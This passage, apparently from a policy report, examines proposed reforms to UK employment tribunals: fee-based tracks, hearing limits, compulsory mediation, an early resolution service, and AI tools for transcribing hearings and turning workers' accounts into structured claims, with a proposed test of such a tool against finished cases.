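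The tracks would give claimants a reason to value their cases realistically, which the present system does not. Two years' earnings for the care worker is £48,000. If she claimed her chatbot's figure of £171,250, she would have to pay a fee and risk paying the employer's legal bill. At an illustrative rate of 2%, the fee would be £3,425, due before the case began. If she claimed the £18,000 she might win, she would pay no fee and face little risk.

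A five-day limit would also free up a lot of time. London South can fit in 16 hearings of more than five days each month. If these had all belonged to the middle track and finished in five days, the region would have saved at least 36 days, enough for seven more five-day hearings. Judges would have to refuse some evidence to meet the limit, and the losing side might appeal on the ground that the hearing was unfair.

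The main objection is that this could deter people with large, genuine losses. If discrimination made the care worker too ill to work again, she could have lost far more than £48,000. She would then face a fee and might have to pay her employer's lawyers, a risk she would be least able to take. After the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling on fees, the government would have to show that a new charge did not stop people like her from claiming. In 2025, ministers ruled out even a modest fee.

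The team also wants compulsory mediation for all claims. Judges have reported a 72% success rate for judicial mediation, but the parties in those cases had agreed to try it. Parties who are required to attend may be less willing to compromise. At half a day each, mediating 50,000 claims would also take 25,000 days of mediators' time, although many disputes would settle first.

An Employment Resolution Service would try to reach people earlier. According to DAC Beachcroft, it would give workers and employers information, encourage workplace mediation and, if that failed, decide how the dispute should proceed. The team would also change the Acas code so that employers and workers try an informal conversation before a formal grievance. That could prevent some of the long AI-written grievances that employers complain about, though a worker whose manager is the problem may have good reason to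 want a written record.

One of the team's proposals would bring tribunals more work by raising the limit on contract claims from £25,000 to £100,000, so that people could bring larger claims there instead of in the civil courts. Withers, writing in June, saw no sign of a timetable for carrying out any of the plan.

### AI tools for tribunals and claimants

The government is testing AI software that transcribes hearings in the employment tribunals. Judges who do not have to write down every answer can listen more closely, and may find it easier to check what a witness said when writing the decision. The software would not reduce the time judges spend reading a 14-page claim, and someone would need to correct wrong names, wrong dates and words misheard because of accents before anyone relied on the transcript.

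The Cambridge team's proposal addresses long claims more directly. They recommend evaluating an AI model that would turn a worker's own account into a timeline and specific legal claims. The care worker would type in her page of facts. The tool would list six dated incidents, prompt her to clarify anything unclear, and suggest which complaint fitted each incident. She would correct the resulting account and confirm that it was hers before the tribunal sent it to the employer.

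This is close to what she asked ChatGPT to do. A tribunal's tool could use the same technology but would have instructions to keep the claim short, apply British law and put every case in the same format.

Employers could reasonably object to the tribunal helping one side prepare its case, so the tool should offer them the same help with their responses. It would be more serious if the tool left out a valid complaint. A worker who trusted an official tool might not notice the omission, and could lose the right to bring that complaint once the time limit passed.

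The tribunals could test for this before letting anyone use the tool. They could give it several hundred accounts from finished cases, with the names removed, and compare its results with the lists of issues that judges drew up. If it regularly missed complaints that later succeeded, it would not be ready.
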